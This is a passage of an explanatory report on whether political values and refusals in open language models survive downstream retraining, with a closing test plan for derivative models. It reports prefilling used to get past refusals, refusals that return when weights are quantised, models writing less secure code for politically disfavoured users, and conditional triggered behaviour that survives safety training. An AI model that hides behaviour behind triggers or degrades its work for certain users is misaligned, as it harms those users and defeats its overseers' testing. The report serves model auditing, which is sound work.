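Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 45% of the main scenarios. The rate was 31% for the model trained without discussion of AI, 51% for the one trained with the stories of bad behaviour, and 9% for the one trained with the stories of good behaviour. In scenarios that the synthetic documents had not covered, the good stories lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad stories had no effect.

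All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the one pretrained with good stories 9%, so the effect of the good stories survived. The model pretrained with bad stories now chose the harmful action less often than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The effects of pretraining can therefore last through post-training, but adding more examples of a behaviour does not always make the finished model more likely to show it.

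Bhatia and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning on example answers has the most influence on the positions a model expresses. They followed pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, repeatedly asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and agreed with human checkers on 92% of a sample. One training dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with an OpenAI model that often gave neutral answers. Training on it increased the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on another dataset, Alpaca, hardly changed the share of neutral answers but increased the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

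The models picked up the most common stance in their training answers. Among the examples closest to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no plan to change the models' stance on immigration.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured different behaviour and varied different stages of training. The table also shows whether the later training addressed the behaviour.

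| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Did later training address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | Pretrained model and instruction data | 32 cognitive biases | No, the data taught general instruction-following |
| Christian and colleagues | Original model, source and amount of preference data | Scores for words about agency and communion | Only incidentally |
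| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining text about AI | Choices between acceptable and harmful actions by an AI | Partly, because the safety examples mostly covered other risks |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and method | Positions on 11 topics | Yes, the data included answers to similar questions |

Pretraining had the most lasting influence on behaviour that later training rarely addressed. Post-training had the most influence on opinions about immigration, where the training data contained many relevant answers with a consistent stance. This fits the formula, although the formula covers only preference training. It also means that neither set of results applies to every value. If a developer trains a model on 40,000 answers about Chinese politics, Bhatia's results are more relevant to its answers about Tiananmen, and Itzhak's to its help with a family budget.

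The studies also use different comparisons. Bhatia's team measured how far each model moved from its starting point and did not study pretraining, while Itzhak's team compared finished models with each other. Two models can both change a lot during fine-tuning and still differ afterwards, so a large change in post-training does not rule out a lasting influence from pretraining.

The amount of training also differed. In Christian's experiments, the inherited gap shrank as the researchers added preference data. Tice's post-training was large for models of that size but simpler than what leading AI companies use, and more safety examples about deception or power-seeking might have reduced the differences further. Calling a tendency "persistent" therefore means only that it outlasted the training in that study.

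### Do models tend to spring back?

A stronger theory is that models actively tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency *elasticity*. They start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits, so the better a model predicts a text, the less space the text takes to store. Training a model on several datasets is then like looking for one code that stores all of them as compactly as possible.

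A model has limited capacity, so it cannot fit every dataset perfectly. A slightly worse fit to a huge dataset adds many bits in total, while a much worse fit to a tiny one adds few. When new data arrives, the most economical response is to sacrifice the fit to the smaller dataset. Ji and colleagues derive a rule for this from their assumptions. If *D*₁ is the pretraining data, *D*₂ the fine-tuning data and Δ the loss of fit caused by a small amount of new data, then, apart from constant factors,

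size of *D*₁ × Δ₁ ≈ size of *D*₂ × Δ₂

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring, which stands for the larger dataset, stretches less. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning set, further training should damage what the model learned in fine-tuning about 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

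The researchers tested two predictions, one of which was that moving a model back toward its starting point should be easier than moving it further away. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three stages. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training error was lower for the later copies trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

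The other prediction is that a model should fall back faster the further fine-tuning has moved it. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline slowed. A similar test with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

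The theorem may not describe fine-tuning in practice. It treats the model as if it learned all the datasets together and reached the best overall compromise, but developers train on them in sequence and usually leave the pretraining text out of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning goal then doesn't reward the model for keeping its fit to that text, and recent data can have more influence than its size suggests. Ji and colleagues also note that the proof depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that they have not tested elasticity across a model's whole training.

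The experiments also have simpler explanations. An earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict, which would lower the error without any tendency to return. In the safety test, the researchers deliberately trained the models on unsafe answers, so the models did not drift back on their own. A very safe model gives unsafe answers a very low probability, and fine-tuning makes its largest corrections to such answers. Such a model also has more safety to lose. These facts alone could make safety decline quickly at first and then slowly. The results show that a little contrary training can undo safety training, but they are weaker evidence that the amount of pretraining data is the cause.

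If elasticity is real, it would not always favour the original developer's values. Suppose a Chinese company pretrained a model on text with many accounts of the Tiananmen protests, then taught it to refuse questions about them. A return to pretrained behaviour would make the model more willing to discuss the protests. If the slant came from state media in the pretraining text instead, as the experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests it can, a return to pretrained behaviour would restore the slant. In both cases, the downstream developer's corrections would be among the most fragile parts of the model, because they are recent and come from a small dataset.

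### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

The toy experiments that found only superficial changes after fine-tuning leave open how long the old structure lasts if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) study this question with an artificial language in which each symbol can be written out in several equivalent ways, much as one idea can be put into different words. They pretrained small models on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the alternatives.

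The deleted alternatives soon fell from about half of the models' output to nearly zero. But the models could still understand a deleted alternative when it appeared earlier in a text, and they still represented it internally as equivalent to the ones they had kept. This lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it began to fade.

Two processes seem to be responsible. The training data steadily pushes the weights away from the deleted alternatives, which changes the output. Each batch of examples also pushes the weights in slightly random directions, and these small movements gradually damage whatever the training no longer uses. If *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, a steady push moves a weight by about *ηt* after *t* steps. Random pushes partly cancel out, so they move it by only about *η*√*t*. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore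 proportional to 1/*η* for the steady push and 1/*η*² for the random ones.

The experiments matched both predictions at three learning rates. They predict that cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the output take ten times as many steps to change, and the internal structure a hundred times as many to fade. The researchers also changed the training goal so that it stopped pushing against alternatives that were already very unlikely. The internal structure still faded at the same rate, which supports the view that random movement causes the fading.

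They found a similar sequence in natural language. A small model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, soon stopped writing French, but its underlying ability in French deteriorated only after about 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately when the researchers reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much less well when they reintroduced it later. English and Turkish, which have less in common, gave similar results. In tests on two small Qwen coding models trained to prefer certain formatting styles, this gap between losing the behavior and losing the ability appeared only in some cases.

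This research covers fine-tuning on example answers that narrow what a model does. It does not cover reinforcement learning or training that adds new facts and arguments, and it did not test political answers. Downstream developers usually train briefly and with a low learning rate, and may add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to protect its skills. Luo and colleagues found that a direct pull toward the pretrained weights could preserve the deleted structure indefinitely. If the finding carries over to political answers, developers have a problem, because the precautions that protect a model's skills would also help preserve whatever produces an unwanted answer.

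Training for much longer is a poor remedy because random changes to the weights can damage anything the new data does not exercise. That includes languages and skills that customers still need, not only propaganda or censorship.

### A recognisable signature is not a value

Fine-tuned models also remain recognisable as relatives of their original models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, taken from tests of reading, knowledge and common sense. They used a separate model to turn the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers, then compressed each tested model's lists into one short signature. Models with similar answers have similar signatures. The method does not need access to the weights, so it can help identify a model's origin when its developer does not disclose it.

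The researchers tested the method on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs. In the main test, the best version had an AUC of 0.992, meaning it would rank a related pair above an unrelated one about 99% of the time. The final test used only about a fifth of these pairs, and the models in a random pair may be easy to tell apart because they often differ in size, age and language. The method might be worse at distinguishing two similar Chinese models.

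Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and measured how far its signature moved from the original. The distance was 0.69 after only 10 examples and 0.80 after 10,000. Most of the signature's overall pattern stayed the same, so a model can remain identifiable after this much training.

We can infer little about values from this persistence. None of the prompts was chosen to test political views, and the method worked just as well when the prompts were strings of random words. A derivative model could keep its original style and typical mistakes while changing every answer about Taiwan, or it could change its style completely and keep its political slant. A signature that reveals a Chinese or American origin is therefore a reason to test for particular values, but not evidence that the model has them.

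### Which values are most likely to survive?

Values that nobody targets are the most likely to survive. A downstream developer trains on the problems it has noticed, and this training does not directly target anything else. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of examples about disputed islands probably won't change a general priority such as individual choice over family duty. The effects of narrow training sometimes spread to other values, but the developer cannot rely on this or predict the direction.

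Diffuse values are also hard to remove, even when a developer knows about them. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen is easy to recognise and affects a limited set of questions, but a mildly favourable tone toward Chinese companies, or an assumption that American institutions are the normal ones, can slightly affect answers on thousands of subjects. If the difference between two answers is too slight for a human judge to notice, both will get about the same reward, and the formula will leave their odds almost unchanged. Christian's results suggest that a large amount of preference data can narrow even a general leaning, but the amount varies with the original model, and the experiments tracked only two dimensions of value.

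Answers are hardest to change when the model has seen too little text to give a different one. In the formula, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however large the reward, and a very low probability is nearly as bad. An answer that starts at 10%, against 90% for its rival, needs a reward advantage of about 2.2*β* to become equally likely. One that starts at one in a million needs about 13.8*β*. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to produce an answer before the reward can make it more likely. In 160,000 answers (16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions), a viewpoint with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer has only about a 15% chance of appearing even once.

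A developer can supply the missing material through example answers or continued pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that continued pretraining can work late in a model's development. At the very end of pretraining, they added 500 million tokens of synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems and the same amount of ordinary text. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw ten times as much of the synthetic text throughout pretraining. The late addition was still more than nine times the size of Arete-27B's training set, and the researchers could generate it because they knew exactly which behaviour they wanted. A developer who needs Uyghur-language writing critical of a government might have to translate sources from other languages and accept the viewpoint of whoever wrote them.

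## How can one tell whether a value is gone or only hidden?

A retrained model may stop showing a tendency in the answers its developer tests but still show it elsewhere, for example in another language or in a routine task that touches on politics. Testers can check those places and examine the model's internal calculations. If the tendency repeatedly shows up in these tests, it is still there. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that it is gone, because no test covers every situation.

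### What a refusal rate leaves out

A lower refusal rate shows that a model answers more questions, but not what the answers contain. If only refusals are measured, any answer would be counted as a success, including the original Qwen's reply to CBS News that China has no forced labour camps for Uyghurs and that Xinjiang has vocational training centres.

Political refusals can also fall because a model trained to be more compliant may refuse less of everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) controls for this by comparing harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. The paper compares Chinese models with American ones, but the same method works for an original model and its derivative. Suppose the refusal rate for political requests falls from 60% in the original to 10% in the derivative, while the rate for other requests falls from 20% to 5%. The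 first drop is 50 percentage points and the second is 15, so only 35 points of the drop in political refusals are specific to politics.

A fixed list of questions also misses any forbidden topic that its writers did not think of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that searches for such topics. The program writes the first words of the model's answer, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. This technique, called prefilling, gets past many refusals because the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. The program then has the model write six requests about each topic on the list, and counts the topic as refused if the model declines at least half of the time. Each refused topic becomes the starting point for another list.

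Rager and colleagues first tried the program on Tulu 3, a model whose developers have published the 36 topics they trained it to refuse. The program found about 30 of them. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, so the program added little. But on a DeepSeek model, the program revealed politically sensitive topics that asking directly did not.

The China Media Project used prefilling to study framing instead of refusals. It made Qwen3's written reasoning begin with a sentence about remembering what its training had taught it to say about China, followed by the start of a numbered list. The model completed the list with rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. The forced sentence implies that such rules exist, so a model could invent some. But the same opening about the United States, Kenya or Belgium produced rules about staying neutral, which suggests a real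 difference in how the model treats China. The China Media Project says the method is still being tested.

### The Vals AI comparison

One of the broadest comparisons is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), which the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2026. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The questions called for facts, opinions or judgements about what governments should do. The models answered in their own words in English, Russian, Spanish, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

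Ozerov also varied the setting. In some prompts, Ozerov told the model it was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. In other tests, the model ran inside software for coding agents, which lets a model use tools to carry out tasks. A separate set of tasks was only indirectly related to politics.

The scores run from −1 for the least pro-China answers to +1 for the most, and mixed answers count as 0. Readers can choose whether a refusal counts as 0, counts as +1 or is left out, and that choice can change the conclusion about a retrained model. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, gives pro-China answers to 30 and critical answers to 30, and retraining turns all 40 refusals into pro-China answers. If refusals count as 0, the average rises from 0 to 0.40, so the model looks worse. If they count as +1, the average stays at 0.40. The retraining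 looks like a complete success if judged only by the refusal rate, which falls from 40% to zero.

This example is extreme, but Ozerov found that the lean no longer shows up mainly as refusals. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the Chinese government's official positions instead, though one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

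Language and context also changed the answers. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and this gap between languages was much larger in Chinese models. Telling Chinese models that they were working in the United States generally reduced their lean towards China. Running them inside the agent software "seemingly" reduced it too, according to Ozerov. A derivative could therefore do well in a test just because the prompt mentioned an American company.

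Forcing the models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. It also made them reason more often about which answer the tester expected, so a short questionnaire may not reliably show how they behave in ordinary use. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) shows another problem with forced choices. When asked to choose between two options, a Qwen model put 99% of its first-token probability on the letters "A" and "B", while a GLM model put all of it on starting a new line. A tester who read only the probabilities of the two letters could mistake the new line for a refusal.

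Some retrained Qwen models were less pro-China than their originals and endorsed official positions less often, but Ozerov found that the original lean "can still creep out". In routine tasks, some models also inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's most recent image model did this too, so such a term doesn't prove that a model is Chinese. People who draft or translate documents with a model may not notice the wording.

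### Refusals that returned at lower precision

The clearest case of a hidden behaviour returning is R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version with 70 billion weights, built on DeepSeek's version of Meta's Llama 3.3. It refused none of the politically sensitive topics with 16-bit weights, but with 8-bit weights it refused ten groups of them, including topics related to Taiwan, human rights and Covid-19. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, it skipped its usual reasoning and apologised, as DeepSeek's own version did.

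A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the 16-bit version during development but was running the 8-bit version in its online service. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The case shows that the training had not removed whatever produced the refusals, at least in this smaller model. Rager and colleagues did not test the full-size R1 1776.

They also did not establish why lower precision had this effect, but the arithmetic of rounding suggests a reason. A common kind of 8-bit quantisation takes a group of weights and stores each weight *w* as a whole number of steps of size *s*:

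stored weight = *s* × round(*w*/*s*), where *s* = largest weight in the group / 127

If the largest weight is 0.5, the step size *s* is about 0.0039. Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight in the group from 0.0200 to 0.0210. That is a change from 5.08 to 5.33 steps, and both round to 5, so the change disappears. The 16-bit format used for most models has steps of only about 0.00012 near 0.02, which are small enough to preserve the change.

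Some small changes survive quantisation. If the steps are about 0.004 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them, a change of 0.001 moves about a quarter of the weights to the next step, so those weights change by about 0.004 instead of 0.001. The average change over many weights stays about right, but each weight now has a rounding error that may be larger than the change from fine-tuning. Quantisation therefore does not restore the original model exactly.

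Even so, these errors can matter where the retrained model is only slightly more likely to show its new behaviour than its old one. If it begins with a direct answer 75% of the time and a refusal 25%, rounding errors that together lower the log-odds of a direct answer by 1.5 would reduce its probability to about 40%. Because the first words influence the rest, the full refusal can then return.

With 4-bit weights, which are common on cheaper hardware, the steps in the same group would be about 18 times larger. A developer can reduce the loss by quantising only the original weights and keeping the fine-tuning in a separate, higher-precision low-rank adapter. Rounding would still introduce errors into the original weights, so the developer would have to test the combination that customers will use.

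### Political cues and insecure code

Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike describes giving DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and adding a phrase about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, one of which had no added phrase, and collected 30,250 answers from each model. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

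An AI judge rated how vulnerable each program was to attack. A human also rated 85 of the programs, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying the vulnerable ones. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any added phrase, and 27.2% of the time with a phrase about an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always accepted them. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program before it refused.

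The figure for Tibet is less certain than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, it is about 48. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline, which makes such a gap more likely. The significant drop in code quality across several related cues (Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong) is stronger evidence.

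CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association then affected its code, a form of emergent misalignment. The model may instead do worse work for any group it associates with danger or crime. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated summary of earlier CrowdStrike results, lists the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code. Many governments outlaw that group, so the worse code it received cannot be a sign of loyalty to Beijing in particular.

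Booz Allen Hamilton looked for a similar effect in five newer models in May 2026, four of them Chinese and one American, Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). In one test, it asked for an administration tool, either for an unspecified user or for a US government agency. When the user was a government agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder and by much smaller amounts for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude. Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The results therefore do not support treating all Chinese models alike.

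The 130% figure has no margin of error, and Booz Allen repeated its key tests at most 15 times per scenario. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports that refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs to score. If a model refuses different requests for different users, the remaining programs can't be compared fairly. The appendix also states that every Chinese model always refused tasks directed against China, but its chart shows average refusal rates between 8% and 80%.

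Booz Allen found no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. The company has an interest in the result, because it sells services for evaluating AI models and recommends banning Chinese models from US government work. Its study partly supports CrowdStrike's, because it used similar prompts and also found worse code after some political cues. But the study is not an exact replication, since it tested other models and its main result concerns a different cue. No independent team appears to have published a replication of either study.

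Neither company reports testing a model that someone had retrained to remove political bias. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training a Meta model on R1's answers, and found that the effects were often more extreme. This shows the behaviour can occur in a related model, but not whether political retraining would remove it. Nous Research's published test of Arete-27B did not cover code security.

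### Comparing models from the inside

*Model diffing* compares the features of two models, which are patterns in their internal activity (their *activations*), to find features that only one of them has. It can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for.

Comparing two unrelated models is difficult because the same idea can correspond to different patterns of numbers in each. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a tool that learns one set of features for both models. They divided the features into three groups, with one for model A only, one for model B only and one for both. The tool then reconstructs each model's activations:

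activations of A ≈ Σ *fᵢ* **a***ᵢ*, using A-only and shared features

activations of B ≈ Σ *fᵢ* **b***ᵢ*, using B-only and shared features

Here *fᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is active, and **a***ᵢ* and **b***ᵢ* are its patterns in the two models. Only about 200 features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. An ordinary version of the tool tends to learn features that help with both models, so it often misses differences between them.

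Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the tool on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of each pair of models, using web text and chat conversations. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, and several narrower features for pro-China narratives. They found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is special among nations, in Llama. They also found a Communist Party feature in a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained.

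The researchers tested what the features did by steering, which means making a feature stronger or weaker while the model writes. Adjusting the Chinese feature increased or decreased censorship and support for the government. Strengthening the American feature made Llama assert American superiority, but weakening it produced no behaviour they could interpret. The evidence for the Chinese feature is therefore better. The American result shows that Llama can produce such claims when the feature is strengthened, but it doesn't show that the feature influences Llama's ordinary answers.

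Finding a feature related to a value does not show that the model has that value in the everyday sense. A model needs some internal pattern for Communist Party positions just to describe them accurately, so even a good derivative may keep one. To establish that the value remains, researchers would have to show that the feature is active when the model answers ordinary questions and that weakening it changes those answers. They would also need to steer the model with unrelated patterns of the same strength for comparison, since any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

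Failing to find a feature doesn't prove that it is absent either. In an artificial test where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the right answer, their method found more of the real differences than the alternatives did, but it missed some and generally reported more false ones. A feature may also lie outside the layers they examined, or rarely become active in the text they used. Neither of their two comparisons was between a censored model and a version retrained to remove the censorship, which is the comparison a downstream developer needs.

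Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to find. Researchers have trained models to behave normally unless a particular cue appears in the prompt, and some of this conditional behaviour survived later safety training. These experiments show that further training cannot be relied on to remove such behaviour, but they are not evidence that Alibaba, Meta or any other company has planted it. If the cue is an unusual phrase that no test contains, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the behaviour.

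### Who decides what is neutral?

Most of these tests depend on someone judging the answers. People can usually agree on what counts as a refusal. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, two AI reviewers classified every response, and their joint verdicts closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480, with an agreement score of 0.94 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judging whether an answer frames a subject fairly is much harder, and two judges with the same leaning can agree and both be wrong.

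AI judges have leanings. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies, each randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated identical policies substantially lower when China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek mostly did not until Chupilkin asked it to justify its ratings. A judge like this might rate a derivative's answer as biased because it cites a Chinese source, even if the information is correct.

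Testers build values into their definitions too. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. The definition is clear and useful, but a model that criticised China unfairly in every answer would get the lowest pro-China score, so a developer who wants neutrality should not aim only for that.

The Swiss company LatticeFlow AI tries to avoid judges altogether. In *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, it breaks the answers of Chinese and Western models into separate claims, measures where the two groups agree or disagree, and derives the neutral point from the data. This avoids having one person define neutrality, but the result still depends on which models the company includes. The middle position can also be wrong, for example when half of the models deny a documented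 massacre and half describe it.

How a refusal counts can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In the original method behind *Model Audit*, a judge chose which of two answers was more favourable to China, and usually chose an answer with content over a refusal. One of Ozerov's scoring options instead counts a refusal as fully pro-China.

Factual claims have a firmer standard because testers can check a date or a casualty estimate against sources. They can then score emphasis separately, using judges from several countries. To test the judges, they can change only the country or source named in an answer and see whether the score changes. If the judges still disagree about the framing, the most accurate result is the range of their scores.

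### A test plan for a derivative model

Suppose a company has retrained a Chinese model to answer political questions openly and wants to know what remains of the old behaviour. It should test the original model, the retrained model and a control copy of the original retrained on the same amount of non-political text, all under the same instructions and without filters. Some tests also need a similar model that never had the behaviour.

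The questions should come in matched pairs, and the people who do the retraining should not see all of them. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) uses 120 sensitive questions about China, eight on each of 15 subjects, and pairs each with a similar question on a non-Chinese topic. That is enough to find a common problem but not a rare one. If the derivative gives a bad answer to 1% of questions, the company needs to ask about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. If the problem may occur in only one language or subject, the company needs about 300 questions in that language or on that subject. Asking the same question many times is not a substitute, because answers to one question tend to resemble each other.

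| Test | Possible result | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask direct questions and score refusals, facts and framing separately | Refusals fall but state-aligned answers do not | Retraining changed whether the model answers, but not its slant |
| Compare the derivative with the control | Both change by a similar amount | The political examples probably did not cause the change |
| Repeat the questions in Chinese and the customers' language | The old answers return in one language | Retraining did not carry over fully to that language |
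| Use subjects absent from the training data, and tasks such as translation or travel writing | The old framing returns | The model learned particular answers more than a general change |
| Vary the stated country of the user, and run the model as an agent | The answers change with the setting | The result in one setting does not apply to the others |
| Test 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions | Refusals return at lower precision | Retraining had suppressed the refusals, and the 16-bit result does not apply to the smaller versions |
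| Prefill the start of the answer or the reasoning | The old rules appear for China but not for other countries | The old behaviour is probably still available |
| Request code for neutral users, government agencies, Uyghur groups and groups banned in many countries | Code is worse only for groups that Beijing opposes | A political association still affects other work |
| Retrain the derivative on a few old-style answers | It relearns the behaviour much faster than the similar model does | Retraining had suppressed most of the behaviour without removing it |
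| Compare internal features and steer them | The old feature is still active, and weakening it improves the answers | Part of the original mechanism still influences the model |

For the code test, the company should run security checks on the programs and hide the customer's name from any judge. For the relearning test, it should also teach both models an unrelated new habit, such as praising Belgium. If the derivative learns this habit faster too, it may just be easier to train.

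Invented countries are useful for checking a model's general priorities, because no retraining set can contain answers about them. *It's the humans, not the data* found that models' bias toward invented countries varied with whether the name sounded English, Chinese, Arabic or Slavic. If a retrained model answers well about Taiwan but still favours an invented Chinese-sounding country in a territorial dispute, the retraining probably changed its answers about Taiwan more than the underlying preference.

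The same plan, with different questions, works for a derivative of an American model. The company could ask about American military interventions and comparable interventions by other countries, or ask for family advice for users in several cultures. It could then check whether the model treats American institutions or individual choice as the default.

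## Do developers in other countries inherit the original values in practice?

The usual argument for expecting inheritance has three premises. First, the original model has its developer's values. Second, retraining preserves most of the tendencies it does not target, because little in the training data would change them. Third, most downstream developers target a language or a skill, not values. If all three premises are true, most derivative models will keep the original developer's values.

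Each premise can fail for a particular model. The original may be less slanted than people assume, retraining for Japanese may accidentally change political answers, or the downstream developer may have worked on values deliberately. The argument also does not account for the retraining data, which can give a derivative foreign values that did not come from the original model.

### What downstream developers try to change

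Developers usually announce what they wanted to improve, so their aims are the easiest part of the argument to check. Japan's government subsidises several derivative models through its GENIAC programme. Two of them, from Rakuten and the Tokyo company ABEJA, started from Chinese models, as did Singapore's SEA-LION, according to the Homeland Security Newswire commentary *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Colville (2026) reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan; Berkeley Investigates Qwen "Lying"* that the Chinese companies 01.AI and DeepSeek built a national model for Kazakhstan, and that Uganda has built one on Qwen for its local languages.

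| Model | Original model | Main aim of the retraining | Published evidence about its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 (Japan) | DeepSeek V3 | Japanese language, culture and customs | A few questions from users |
| ABEJA's Japanese model | Qwen2.5 | Japanese language | None known |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Qwen3 for the current flagship | Southeast Asian languages | None known on political answers |
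| Kazakhstan's national model | Chinese, from 01.AI and DeepSeek | Not known | None known |
| Uganda's model | Qwen | Local languages | None known |
| Sakana's first Namazu models (March 2026) | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-120B | Japanese culture, values and safety requirements | Maker's own figure for refusals |
| Sakana Namazu (August 2026) | Kimi K2.6 | Japanese business use, fewer refusals, less bias | Maker's own neutrality test |
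| Sakana Namazu Small (November 2026) | Nemotron 3 Nano, pretrained only | Conversation, web research and long documents | None known |

Most of these developers wanted better performance in a particular language, as the argument assumes. But without tests of how the models for Kazakhstan or Uganda answer political questions, nobody can say whether they kept any Chinese framing.

Rakuten's tests show how a developer can work on a model's cultural knowledge without examining its political values. According to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026), the company used its own bilingual data and expected the model to understand Japanese culture and customs better. It tested the model on Japanese cultural knowledge, history, graduate-level reasoning, competition mathematics and following instructions. A model could do well on all of these tests and still give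 DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan.

The users who suspected a Chinese origin had also asked about the war between Japan and China. 世界新聞網 reports that the model's answers listed crimes by the Japanese army, including those of Unit 731, which carried out biological warfare experiments on prisoners. The answers also included the statement that the Tokyo trials had established Japan's responsibility for war crimes. Historians in many countries would give a similar account, so these answers are poor evidence of Chinese influence. They would suggest inheritance only if models from other countries usually answered differently, and the users seem not to have checked this.

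Rakuten's announcement did not name DeepSeek, and the company added DeepSeek's licence notice only after users found the connection. Customers cannot tell which values to test for if they do not know which model a product is based on.

Sakana AI is the main exception in the table. ASCII's *Sakana AI、「Sakana Chat」公開 日本向けに調整したオープンウェイトモデルを採用* reports that the company retrained its first Namazu models to be more neutral and accurate about Japan, international politics, history and diplomacy. Two of the three original models were American, so Sakana did not treat foreign values as a problem only in Chinese models. However, Sakana reported a fall in refusals for only one of the three. The published figures do not show how much the Llama and gpt-oss versions changed, or in what direction.

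Sakana emphasised skills for its newest model. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes a model of 30 billion weights that the company built from the pretrained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, doing all the later training itself. On average over 25 tests, it beat NVIDIA's own post-trained version and another NVIDIA model with about four times as many weights. Sakana highlights its results in web research, following instructions, long documents and knowledge. A pretrained model has few refusals to remove, which may be why neutrality gets less attention here than it did with Kimi. It may also be that Japanese users notice American leanings less than they notice Chinese ones.

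### Japanese models built on Qwen

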